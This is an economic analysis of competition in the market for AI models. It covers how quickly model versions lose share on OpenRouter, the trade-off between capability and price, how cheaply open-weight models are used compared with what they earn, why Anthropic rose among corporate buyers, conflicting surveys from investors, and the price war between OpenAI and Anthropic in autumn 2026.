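To find out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. They assumed that the appeal of these versions was constant, so a fall in their combined share meant that the alternatives had improved. They then attributed the fall to the products that had gained share.

Of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year, 84% went to newer versions from rival developers and 14% to newer versions from the same developer. Almost none went to older versions whose prices had been cut. The split is uncertain, partly because it is based on 28 versions and partly because customers may find it easier to switch between versions from the same developer. Allowing for easier switching raises the same developer's portion to about a third of the loss, which is still less than the rivals' portion.

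This seems to contradict Fradkin, who saw Claude users move mainly to a newer Claude. Zhang and colleagues found the same thing in that case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of its successor's release. But that release was unusual, and before-and-after charts are a poor way to detect losses to rivals. The leading versions faced a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks. A typical version's share fell by 23% in the four weeks after such a release, and by 21% in the few four-week periods without one. Customers take weeks to move, so the effects of successive releases overlap, and a chart of any single release will miss most of them.

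The longer record is better evidence of where customers end up, and it goes against the prediction that market shares would stop following releases. At least on OpenRouter, a developer that stops releasing models loses customers. By the researchers' formula, one with 27% of the market would lose share at a rate of about 87% a year.

A developer that keeps releasing new models can hold its position much longer than any one of those models can. After a release puts a developer ahead, its lead in capability over the other leading developers shrinks by 40% to 50% in a year, but Zhang and colleagues detected no decay over that year in the extra revenue that came with the lead. So a customer may stop using each Claude model within months and still be an Anthropic customer a year later.

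### Separating quality from price

A version could lose share because rivals are better or because they are cheaper. To separate the two, the researchers needed a measure of quality that stayed comparable as the tests changed. They took the results of 40 tests from Artificial Analysis and estimated how hard each test was and how well it separated strong models from weak ones. They then gave each version the single capability score that best explained its test results. Versions evaluated on both old and new tests linked the results on a common scale. One unit on this scale is the standard deviation of capability among priced models, and the best available model improved by about one unit a year.

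They then fitted an equation to the weekly data:

ln(version's share ÷ outside share) = 2.74 × capability − 0.69 × ln(price) + other features + developer effect + week effect + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the outside share covers free models, models without test scores and small models grouped together in the data. The other features include speed and how much text the model can take in at once. The developer effect captures whatever is constant about a company, including its brand, so the estimate for capability comes from comparing model versions from the same developer.

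Suppose two versions are alike except that one is 0.25 units better, about three months of progress at the frontier. The better version would get about twice as many tokens (exp(2.74 × 0.25) ≈ 1.98). If it also cost twice as much, the higher price would cut its use by 38%, but it would still get 23% more tokens than the other version and earn about two and a half times as much.

The same equation explains why old versions lose share. A version stays at one level while its rivals gain about 1.03 units a year. Multiplying that gain by 2.74 gives a yearly loss of about 2.8 on the logarithmic scale, or 94% of the version's share. The researchers also calculated where share went without using either number, and found a loss of 92% to all other products.

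The capability estimate held up when Epoch AI's index was used instead and when each developer's appeal was allowed to change from quarter to quarter. It may still include the effect of qualities that tests miss, such as reliability, if a developer's higher-scoring models also tend to be more reliable.

The price estimate is much less certain. Expensive models are often better in ways that tests don't measure, which hides some of the effect of price on demand. The researchers needed a change in relative prices unrelated to quality, so they tried using DeepSeek's very cheap releases of January 2025. But they got similar answers when they repeated the calculation for every eight-week period in their data, so the method wasn't picking up an effect of DeepSeek's prices.

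There is also an economic reason to doubt the 0.69 estimate. It implies that a 10% price rise would reduce a typical version's token use by only about 6%. Revenue would rise and costs would fall, so any developer seeking more immediate profit should keep raising its price. Either buyers are more sensitive to price than the estimate implies, or developers are holding prices down to win customers for later. Other methods in the study give values from 0.87 to about 2. At 2, the version that is three months ahead and twice as expensive would get half as many tokens as its rival and earn about the same revenue. A lead clearly attracts customers, but the data aren't enough to determine how much extra a developer can charge for it.

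Capability also matters somewhat less than it did. Its estimated effect on use was 3.19 before May 2025 and 2.56 afterwards, when customers concentrated on a few frontier versions of similar quality. The advantage in use from a 0.25-unit lead in capability therefore fell from 2.2 times to 1.9 times. This change is consistent with convergence, but it is small.

### Programmers leave first

How quickly customers move depends heavily on what they use the model for. The table shows selected uses from Zhang and colleagues' data. The last column gives the effect of a 0.25-unit lead on a version's share, calculated from their estimates up to May 2025.

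| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share | Effect of a 0.25-unit lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 2.1 times the share |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 1.7 times |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 1.5 times |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 1.7 times |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 1.7 times |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 1.5 times |
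| Translation | 0.9% | no measurable loss | 1.6 times |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 1.1 times |

The estimates in the middle of the last column are too close to rank, and data up to October 2026 give lower figures throughout, but programming is still highest and trivia lowest. This fits the idea that a better model is worth most where mistakes spoil long pieces of work, and that older models are good enough for trivia.

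Programming tools also make switching easier. A company that runs a coding agent can change the model for all its users at once, and it buys so many tokens that it recovers the cost of testing a new model within weeks. A new frontier version typically became one of a coding app's ten most-used models in the same week it appeared on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that old versions lost share because apps replaced them, rather than because those apps lost business.

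Agents now account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's report on corporate AI. Agent traffic tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and overtook human traffic in early February 2026. By autumn, agent traffic had grown a further 37-fold, while human traffic had grown fivefold.

Useful work has not grown as fast as these numbers. An agent that takes 40 steps and sends 50,000 tokens of code and history at each one uses two million input tokens, while a person's question might use a few hundred. Much of the agent's input is text the model has already processed, and developers charge far less for it. Consistent with this, Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of spending rose more slowly than their share of tokens.

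### Open-weight models: a fifth of the use, a twenty-fifth of the money

According to Menlo Ventures, open-weight models account for 19% of corporate usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Suppose companies use 100 million tokens and pay $1 per million for the 19 million that come from open-weight models. If that $19 is 4% of their spending, the other 81 million tokens cost about $456, or $5.60 per million. The average token from a closed model would then cost between five and six times as much, close to the ratio Nicolas found on OpenRouter in October.

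Menlo Ventures has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, and its figures are estimates. The previous edition of its report, *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), combined a survey of about 500 US decision-makers with a model of the market. But other sources show the same gap between share of tokens and share of spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models had 29% of tokens and less than 4% of spending in June, while Anthropic had 32% of tokens and 61% of spending. A commentary in Fortune (2026) put Anthropic at about 12% of tokens and roughly half of spending on OpenRouter.

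Part of the gap is a lower price for similar quality. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. More than 20 companies compete to host some open-weight models, so their developers can't control the price as Anthropic can with Claude.

Even hosts selling the same model don't compete on price alone. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% gains only about 12% more use, whereas simple theory predicts that the cheapest host would get all of it. Hosts differ in speed and in how they handle data, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some requests. In Zhang and colleagues' data, developers of open-weight models typically listed prices 3.7 times those of the cheapest outside host for the same model, although list prices don't show how many customers paid them. Buyers are therefore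 unlikely to choose between merely similar models on price alone.

Companies also use different models for different work. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers used the most capable models for programming and the least capable for translation. For translation, they paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens. A firm might use a cheap model to sort a million customer messages and an expensive one to fix its software. The cheap model would process most of the tokens but bring in little of the revenue, and it would not have displaced the expensive model from any work that model could do profitably.

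If companies are sorting their work between cheap and closed models, the cheap models mostly add new uses, and spending on the frontier developers' closed models can keep growing. If cheap models are replacing closed ones on the same tasks, each gain in their usage takes more spending away from closed models than it adds to cheap ones. The totals don't show which is happening, and both probably are.

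The balance between open and closed models is also still shifting. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, described an equilibrium with open-weight models at roughly 30% of tokens. By June 2026, open-weight models from Chinese developers alone had more than half, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. The shift is slower among ordinary businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that, among businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp, the share paying for a service that hosts open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

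### The customers who are missing

OpenRouter's data leave out the two largest groups of buyers: big companies with negotiated contracts, and people who use the developers' own products, such as ChatGPT. The typical OpenRouter customer is a young software firm that wants to be able to switch models. OpenRouter's fee gives large customers that have settled on one developer a good reason to buy direct. A company that spends $10 million a year on Claude would pay about $550,000 extra to buy it through OpenRouter. OpenRouter customers also pay list prices, so the data don't show the discounts that developers give elsewhere.

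Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly, because they have tested and approved a particular model for each system. In consumer apps, an old version can lose its users even faster than on OpenRouter, because the developer can switch them to a new one. When OpenAI changes the default model in ChatGPT, millions of people start using the new model without having chosen it, and they are still OpenAI's customers.

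## Anthropic's rise among corporate buyers: better models or better selling

OpenRouter's customers can change models in seconds, but larger companies buy through negotiated contracts, cloud accounts and seats for their staff, which gives a good sales force more chances to influence the choice. Even so, the leading supplier changed there too, from OpenAI to Anthropic, which had no product as famous as ChatGPT. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of companies' API spending rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in September 2025 and 55% a year later. OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, then rose to 31% in 2026.

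### Five estimates and the releases between them

The table sets Menlo's estimates beside the Anthropic releases that preceded them. The 2024 figures come from that year's Menlo report, as quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (Willison, 2024). The July figures come from a mid-year update (Menlo Ventures, 2025), and those for 2023 and November 2025 come from the firm's annual report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025).

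| Date of estimate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's releases since the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | |
| November 2024 | 24% | 34% | not given | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
| July 2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude 4 and Claude Code (by May 2025) |
| November 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and its successors |

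The release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet may explain the first jump. Menlo reported at the time that some companies had switched to it from OpenAI's GPT-4 when it became the best model available. But companies cited security and safety (46%) and price (44%) about as often as performance (42%) as reasons for changing models.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 just as the November 2025 survey was ending, so the model can't explain the rise to 40%, but it could explain part of the later rise to 55%. During that later rise, OpenAI's share also grew, by four points, while Google lost 12 points (a later section covers why) and the smaller developers together lost seven.

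Menlo's estimates are months apart, so almost any event in between could explain a change from one to the next. Anthropic's revenue figures are closer together. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* collects the company's statements of annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The figure was over $5 billion in early September 2025, about $9 billion at the end of that year, $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and more than $30 billion on 6 April. Growth therefore rose from roughly 16% a month in late 2025 to about 45% a month in early 2026.

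This is the sharpest turn in the record, and it came within weeks of both Opus 4.5 and a new partnership with Microsoft. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which now sells Claude. Because the better model and the wider sales channel arrived almost together, the revenue figures alone can't separate their effects.

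### Why the surveys name different leaders

Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, reached a very different result. It surveyed 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of these companies' spending on models at about 56%.

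Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, so it can observe their purchases directly. Ramp (2026) counts a business as a developer's customer in any month when it paid that developer anything. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), gives the figures for October. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) describes Menlo's latest sample.

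| | Menlo Ventures | Wang and colleagues | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | about 400 US decision-makers who control over $4 billion of AI spending | 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, without coding startups | more than 85,000 US businesses that use Ramp |
| Definition | share of companies' API spending | share of spending on AI models | share of firms that paid the developer anything that month |
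| Date | September 2026 | published January 2026 | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 55% | 44% of companies use it in production | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 56% of spending; 78% of companies use it in production | 40.6% |
| Owner's interest | has invested in Anthropic | has invested in OpenAI | sells software for managing AI spending |

Ramp's percentages count customers, so they are a poor measure of spending. A firm with a single $20 seat counts as much as one that spends $10 million. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. In a sample of 85,000, that would be about 850 firms, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm that pays for AI spends about $16 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200.

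Large companies are also scarce in Ramp's data. Marshall (2026) notes in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that these companies often buy models through negotiated contracts or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ramp's sample has grown since April 2025, when it included just over 30,000 firms (Ramp, 2025). Ramp also changed how it tracks each vendor's customers in 2026 (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). Small movements over a long period may therefore reflect these changes in method.

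The two investors' surveys both measure spending, but Menlo put OpenAI's share at 27% in November 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz published a figure of 56% only two months later. The difference in dates doesn't explain the gap. Andreessen Horowitz left out coding startups, many of which buy heavily from Anthropic, but that isn't enough to explain it either. Even if those startups bought nothing from OpenAI, they would have to account for 52% of all spending to lower OpenAI's share from 56% to 27%.

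Some of the remaining gap may come from ChatGPT seats, which Menlo counts as applications rather than API use. The choice of respondents probably matters too. Andreessen Horowitz drew the executives it surveyed from a research vendor's database rather than at random. Menlo weights answers by the size of each company's use, so a few heavy users can move its result. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), which compares these sources, points out that in the disagreement that remains, each investor's number favors its own interests. That is a good reason not to rely on either number alone, though it doesn't prove bias.

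Menlo changed the definition of its market shares during 2025. In July, the shares described how much of companies' work ran on each model, and Menlo said explicitly that they did not measure spending. By December, it was describing them as estimated shares of spending, inferred from use and checked against reported revenue. It also applied the new description to its earlier figures of 12% and 24%. A developer's share of use can differ greatly from its share of spending, as with open-weight models, so part of Anthropic's rise from 32% to 40% could come from the change of definition.

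Menlo also changed its definition of the whole market. It first put companies' AI spending in 2025 at $37 billion, but its 2026 report gives $33 billion for "deployment" in the same year. The $4 billion difference equals what Tully and colleagues had counted as infrastructure for training and adapting models. The change affects the total's growth more than the API shares, because the API was already a separate category. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares Menlo's $37 billion with the $100 billion to $135 billion obtained by adding up suppliers' worldwide sales.

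Revenue is a rough guide to which developer leads among corporate buyers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic expected annualised revenue above $65 billion this year and OpenAI above $40 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that businesses provide more than 90% of Anthropic's revenue and 60% of OpenAI's. Together, these figures imply business revenue of about $58 billion for Anthropic and $24 billion for OpenAI.

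Anthropic and OpenAI record revenue from cloud sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. But this difference could explain Anthropic's reported lead only if cloud companies kept almost 60% of everything businesses pay for Claude, so Anthropic very probably does lead now.

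Anthropic may still have been behind OpenAI in total business sales in January, when Wang and colleagues published their survey, even if it was already ahead in API sales. With the same split between businesses and consumers, OpenAI's revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025 would have included about $12 billion from businesses, compared with $8 billion for Anthropic.

### The case for coding quality

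Anthropic gained most in the work its models did best. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, it led in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI led in general chatbots, customer support and finding information inside the company. A better sales force should have raised Anthropic's share across all of these, so better models are the likelier explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the uses in which OpenAI led were also the ones companies adopted first, when OpenAI had little competition.

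Test results are also consistent with the better-models explanation. Tully and colleagues say Anthropic led the coding rankings for almost 18 months from June 2024. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported the best score on most major tests, but the model trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Menlo put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54% that month and OpenAI's at 21%.

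A lead in coding matters a lot because coding makes up most of the market. SemiAnalysis attributes more than 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recurring revenue to coding, including sales through other companies' tools. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department at the firms it tracks. Anthropic could therefore have become the largest corporate supplier even if its models were only average at everything else.

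The way Claude first reached programmers also points to quality. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had an early start and GitHub's existing users, but the startup Cursor let programmers choose among models, so they could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it came out. Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before hiring anyone to sell to large companies. Many employers got Claude because their programmers were already using it, with little involvement from Anthropic's salespeople.

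The events of 2026 are harder to explain this way. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, even though the company ranked first or tied for first on the Intelligence Index at the time. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. All three Opus models had topped the Index.

Perhaps users saw faults that the tests missed. But if the only evidence for a model's practical quality is how well it sells, the claim that better models win can't be tested, because any model that sells well counts as better. A measure independent of sales would help, such as how often a program's maintainers accept each model's changes in ordinary work.

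Besides model quality and salesmanship, buyers considered cost and data rules. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports Kharazian's view that OpenAI's new products appealed to programmers, while Claude Fable struggled because of its cost and its rules on data. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days, a term that may force a bank or hospital to turn down the best model.

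### What Claude Code added

Claude Code reads a company's code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. It became generally available in mid-2025 and reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By February 2026 that figure had passed $2.5 billion, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total.

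A lead in quality brings in revenue unusually fast with coding agents, because an agent uses far more tokens than a person asking questions. Menlo estimates that companies' spending on the frontier developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Spending on other companies' coding tools also nearly tripled, to $10 billion, so most of the growth was new demand rather than business taken from Cursor and its peers.

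The link between Claude Code and the rise in Anthropic's API share is indirect. When Menlo Ventures sized the API market in July 2025, it left out revenue from Claude Code, which it treats as an application. Programmers who liked Claude Code may have persuaded their employers to use Claude in other systems, or they may equally have liked both because of the underlying model.

Claude Code is also a sales channel. Individual programmers can subscribe without speaking to anyone, and their companies may sign a contract later. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users, compared with 7% for ordinary software. Their estimate would be close to 40% if it included employees who pay for tools themselves. Better models and better selling therefore can't be strictly separated in Anthropic's rise, because a good product led to some sales that elsewhere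 would have required salespeople.

### More clouds and a narrower focus

When a company buys Claude through Amazon, the charge appears on a bill it already pays, under a contract its lawyers have already approved. Large buyers value that convenience. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65% of respondents preferred established suppliers when they had a choice, citing trust, simpler purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems.

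Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it can reach most large companies. Amazon has an unusually strong reason to promote Claude because its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in an April filing, according to Fortune (2026).

Other evidence suggests that cloud providers were not the main cause. About 80% of the executives in the survey were comfortable using models hosted by their developers, up from about 40% in March 2024, so Anthropic was gaining share as companies needed intermediaries less. The agreement with Microsoft also can't explain the jump in agent traffic on OpenRouter after Opus 4.5 came out, because customers there don't need a cloud contract.

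Some observers credit Anthropic's rise to its focus on organisations. Anthropic gets nine tenths of its revenue from businesses and can design its product, security and support around them, while OpenAI has also had to serve hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. The 46% of companies that named security and safety as a reason for changing models in 2024 may have been looking for a supplier like Anthropic. But the same revenue split would appear if Anthropic had tried to win consumers and failed. A constant focus also can't explain why Anthropic's rise suddenly accelerated in early 2026, though it could have helped the company keep the customers its models attracted.

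Sales figures for each cloud could largely settle whether Claude's growth after November 2025 came from its arrival on Azure or from Opus 4.5. If spending on Claude rose much more among companies that buy nearly all their software through Azure than among companies that buy through Amazon, where Claude was already on sale, the new sales channel would explain much of the growth. If spending rose equally fast in both groups, Opus 4.5 would be the better explanation.

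If Anthropic's focus on organisations wins sales regardless of model quality, the clearest evidence would be companies choosing it for work where Claude is no better than its rivals, such as customer support or document search. There was little sign of this by late 2025, when OpenAI still led in both. On present evidence, coding quality best explains how Anthropic's rise began. Claude Code then made each customer worth far more, and cloud providers probably added to the growth, though nobody outside these companies can measure by how much.

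### Loyal customers with two suppliers

In July 2025, Menlo Ventures asked 150 technical decision-makers whether they had switched suppliers or upgraded models over the past year. Only 11% had changed supplier, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had done neither. Anthropic's users upgraded quickly. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% were using Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had dropped from 83% to 16%.

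Market shares changed a lot even though few customers left. This can happen when customers add a second supplier and spend more with it than with the first. Suppose 100 companies each spend $1 million a year with OpenAI. A year later, they each spend $1.5 million with OpenAI and $2 million with Anthropic because they have started using agents for coding. OpenAI has kept every customer and its sales have grown by half, but its share of their spending has fallen from 100% to 43%.

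Menlo's figures show a similar pattern, with API spending growing from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $12.5 billion a year later. OpenAI's share fell from 34% to 27%, but its sales would still have risen from $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion. Anthropic's would have risen from $0.8 billion to $5 billion, so it took about 46% of the added spending. In a market growing this quickly, a supplier can keep all its old customers and still lose the lead by winning too little of the new work.

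Many companies pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian doesn't report the overlap, but in his October figures 44.8% of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is at least half of the firms that paid for AI and 70% of OpenAI's customers. Among the large companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% were using or testing models from three or more developers, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

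A company that has accounts with two developers can shift spending from one to the other without changing suppliers. Marshall reports that in the week of 7 September 2026, OpenRouter's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. This was around the time GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Intelligence Index.

The shift did not last among the firms that track their token use through Ramp. Between late September and late October, Anthropic's share of their token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, and OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Much of that change came from OpenAI's lower prices. Its average price per token fell by 42% during a period of heavy discounting, while its share of tokens fell by only three percentage points. Over the same months, the proportion of firms paying each developer barely changed.

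Costa argues that companies add suppliers because the leading models have become better at different things. The experience of Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, supports this view. Harvey originally used only OpenAI's models, but in its 2025 tests, seven models beat its original system, including three from other developers. Google's Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 was best at pre-trial analysis, so Harvey now sends each task to a suitable model. If most buyers resemble Harvey, each developer can charge extra for the tasks its models do best.

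JPMorgan's reasons are different. The bank built a portal for more than 200,000 employees, which can switch between outside models, and its head of data said it did not want "to be beholden to any one model provider". Being able to switch lets a buyer credibly threaten to leave, and a company needs this protection most when the models can replace one another. Costa cites the portal as a sign that companies intend to keep using several developers permanently. They could have good reason to do so even if the models became interchangeable.

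Companies are also signing shorter contracts. In Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), technology executives said that 55% of their contracts had historically lasted 25 to 36 months. Only 25% of the executives said that was now the usual length, while 48% said 13 to 24 months. The survey covers all business technology, so AI contracts may differ. But a customer that already uses two developers and renews every year or so has frequent chances to ask each for a lower price.

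## Replit, Rippling and the price war of autumn 2026

Companies with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI could ask each for a lower price, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was willing to offer one. In late October, The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* named several companies that had moved work away from Claude after OpenAI undercut Anthropic's prices. If similar quality pushes prices towards cost, the effect should appear early among these customers.

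### Two customers that moved

Rippling sells software for human resources departments and has hundreds of engineers who write code with AI. In May, they used Anthropic's models for 57% of their coding work and OpenAI's for 16%. By October, OpenAI's share had risen to 52% and Anthropic's had fallen to 18%. The share of all other suppliers rose only from 27% to 30%, so nearly everything Anthropic lost went to OpenAI. Rippling's chief executive said the company had wanted to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper, according to *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that recounts The Information's reporting.

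Replit makes an app in which people build software by describing what they want. It had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would not extend an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spend more. OpenAI offered more than 30% off on a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI. Changing the code took hours and rolling the change out across its products took a few days, less time than Replit had spent negotiating its previous contract with Anthropic.

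Replit's switch is better evidence than Rippling's of how price affects customers' choices. Between May and October, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while many users disliked Anthropic's Opus models, so Rippling's engineers may have moved partly because OpenAI's models had improved. Replit could see the same releases and still planned to stay with Anthropic until the two companies quoted their prices. However, Replit also had other ties to OpenAI, as the two had announced a joint product in August and promised more.

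Neither switch had much effect on Anthropic's finances. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million. A $100 million contract brings in about $25 million a quarter, so losing Replit entirely would have reduced that revenue by about 0.15%. The Information chose these companies because they had switched, so their cases show that large customers can leave quickly but give little indication of how many did.

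### Why resellers switch first

Replit, like other makers of coding tools such as Cursor and Cognition, buys tokens and sells subscriptions. Suppose such a company charges a user $20 a month, spends $12 on tokens and $5 on everything else, and keeps $3. A 30% discount on tokens would save it $3.60 and more than double its profit.

An ordinary employer has less to gain. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month and uses $1,000 of tokens, a 30% discount saves $300, or 2% of the engineer's pay. A cheaper model that made the engineer 3% slower would cost the employer more than it saved. But among the heaviest-spending 1% of firms on Ramp, the median firm spends $10,200 per employee on AI each month, and the same discount would save about $3,000 of that. Those firms have almost as much reason as a reseller to shop around, which may be why Rippling did.

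Resellers can also switch models more easily, because they choose the model inside their own software. Replit's users did not have to learn or sign anything. A bank whose staff have spent a year building habits around Claude can't switch just by editing a few lines of code.

Cursor also moved work from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's and Grok, but this was after SpaceX bought the company, so price is only one possible reason.

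OpenAI seems to have understood that a customer who leaves Anthropic in hours can leave OpenAI just as quickly. It offered DataCamp, a training company, 40% off its models if DataCamp's staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead of Claude Code. Atomicwork, which automates IT support, began training new engineers on Codex after OpenAI and one of its investors gave it free credits. Atomicwork still expected to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year, compared with almost $300,000 on Codex. In both cases OpenAI gave up revenue on its models to get engineers used to Codex, because a coding tool is harder to replace than a model. This resembles the strategy Xu and colleagues derived of charging little at first to keep the customer later.

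However, developers can use a company's coding tool without using its models. According to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*, some programmers liked Claude Code enough to keep it but replaced Anthropic's models with cheaper ones, including OpenAI's.

### What happens when a customer reaches its cap

Large customers usually promise to spend a fixed amount over a year in return for a discount. Managers at three software firms that buy from both developers put the discount at about 15%, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic’s Hard Cap vs OpenAI’s Soft Touch* (2026), which is again based on The Information's reporting. The developers differ in what they do once a customer has spent the promised amount.

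Suppose a company commits $10 million for the calendar year at 15% off. Its use grows faster than planned, and it reaches the cap at the end of August. For the remaining four months it needs tokens with a list price of $5.9 million.

| Seller | Rule once the customer reaches the cap | Cost of the last four months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the discount ends at once, unless the customer signs a new agreement | $5.9 million |
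| OpenAI | the discount lasts for the rest of the month and one month more, then ends | $5.7 million |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | the discount typically continues until the agreement expires | $5.0 million |

With Anthropic, the price of each additional token rises by about 18%, because the customer goes from paying 85 cents to paying a dollar. One manager said of Anthropic's approach, "The second you hit the cap, you get phone calls and emails." OpenAI's rule saves this customer only about $0.2 million compared with Anthropic's, but it also gives them a month to negotiate before the price goes up.

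A hard cap most affects the customers whose use is growing fastest, and rivals want those customers most. Reaching the cap gives them a reason to ask OpenAI for a quote. Replit's dispute was broadly similar, because Anthropic made the old discount depend on a larger commitment.

Anthropic nevertheless had a reason to be strict. It was short of computing power for most of the year, and in the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A developer that has to rent machines at a high price to serve extra tokens does not want to discount them. A larger customer commitment would let Anthropic rent the machines earlier and more cheaply.

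Most of Anthropic's revenue lacks that protection. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the share prospectus that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been steering organisations towards multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered, less than its second-quarter revenue. Its own commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion by early November.

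### The price cuts

OpenAI had begun cutting its public prices before the October report. On 30 July it reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Replit made Luna the default for its paying subscribers three weeks later. Replit's software sends a request to a stronger model when Luna is not good enough, then returns to Luna as soon as possible. In the early autumn OpenAI also halved the price of new models for customers who buy through intermediaries such as OpenRouter and Vercel. OpenRouter said the discounts led more of its customers to choose OpenAI. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, went from buying mostly from Anthropic to buying mostly from OpenAI within six months.

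It is unclear whether OpenAI gave up profit on Luna. Its head of core products told Forlini that the company could cut the price because it had learned to run the model more efficiently. If the cost of running it also fell by 80%, OpenAI keeps the same percentage margin at the new price. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues instead that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving customers and that lenders are covering the difference. Parekh notes that OpenAI expected its computing costs to be well above its revenue this year. Those costs include training, though, so they don't show that OpenAI loses money on each token it sells.

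Nolan, citing the share prospectus, reports that Anthropic cut prices when it released new versions of its models. Among the cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at the same list price as GPT-6 Luna. Later in the autumn Anthropic, which had held out against Replit, was offering discounts as its rival had. The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* reports this discounting and describes the company's efforts to grow beyond coding.

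### When three points are worth eight times the price

When OpenAI launched its new models in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised "half the price per token, and even less per task". The price per task matters more to a buyer because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Artificial Analysis measured the average cost per task when it introduced version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

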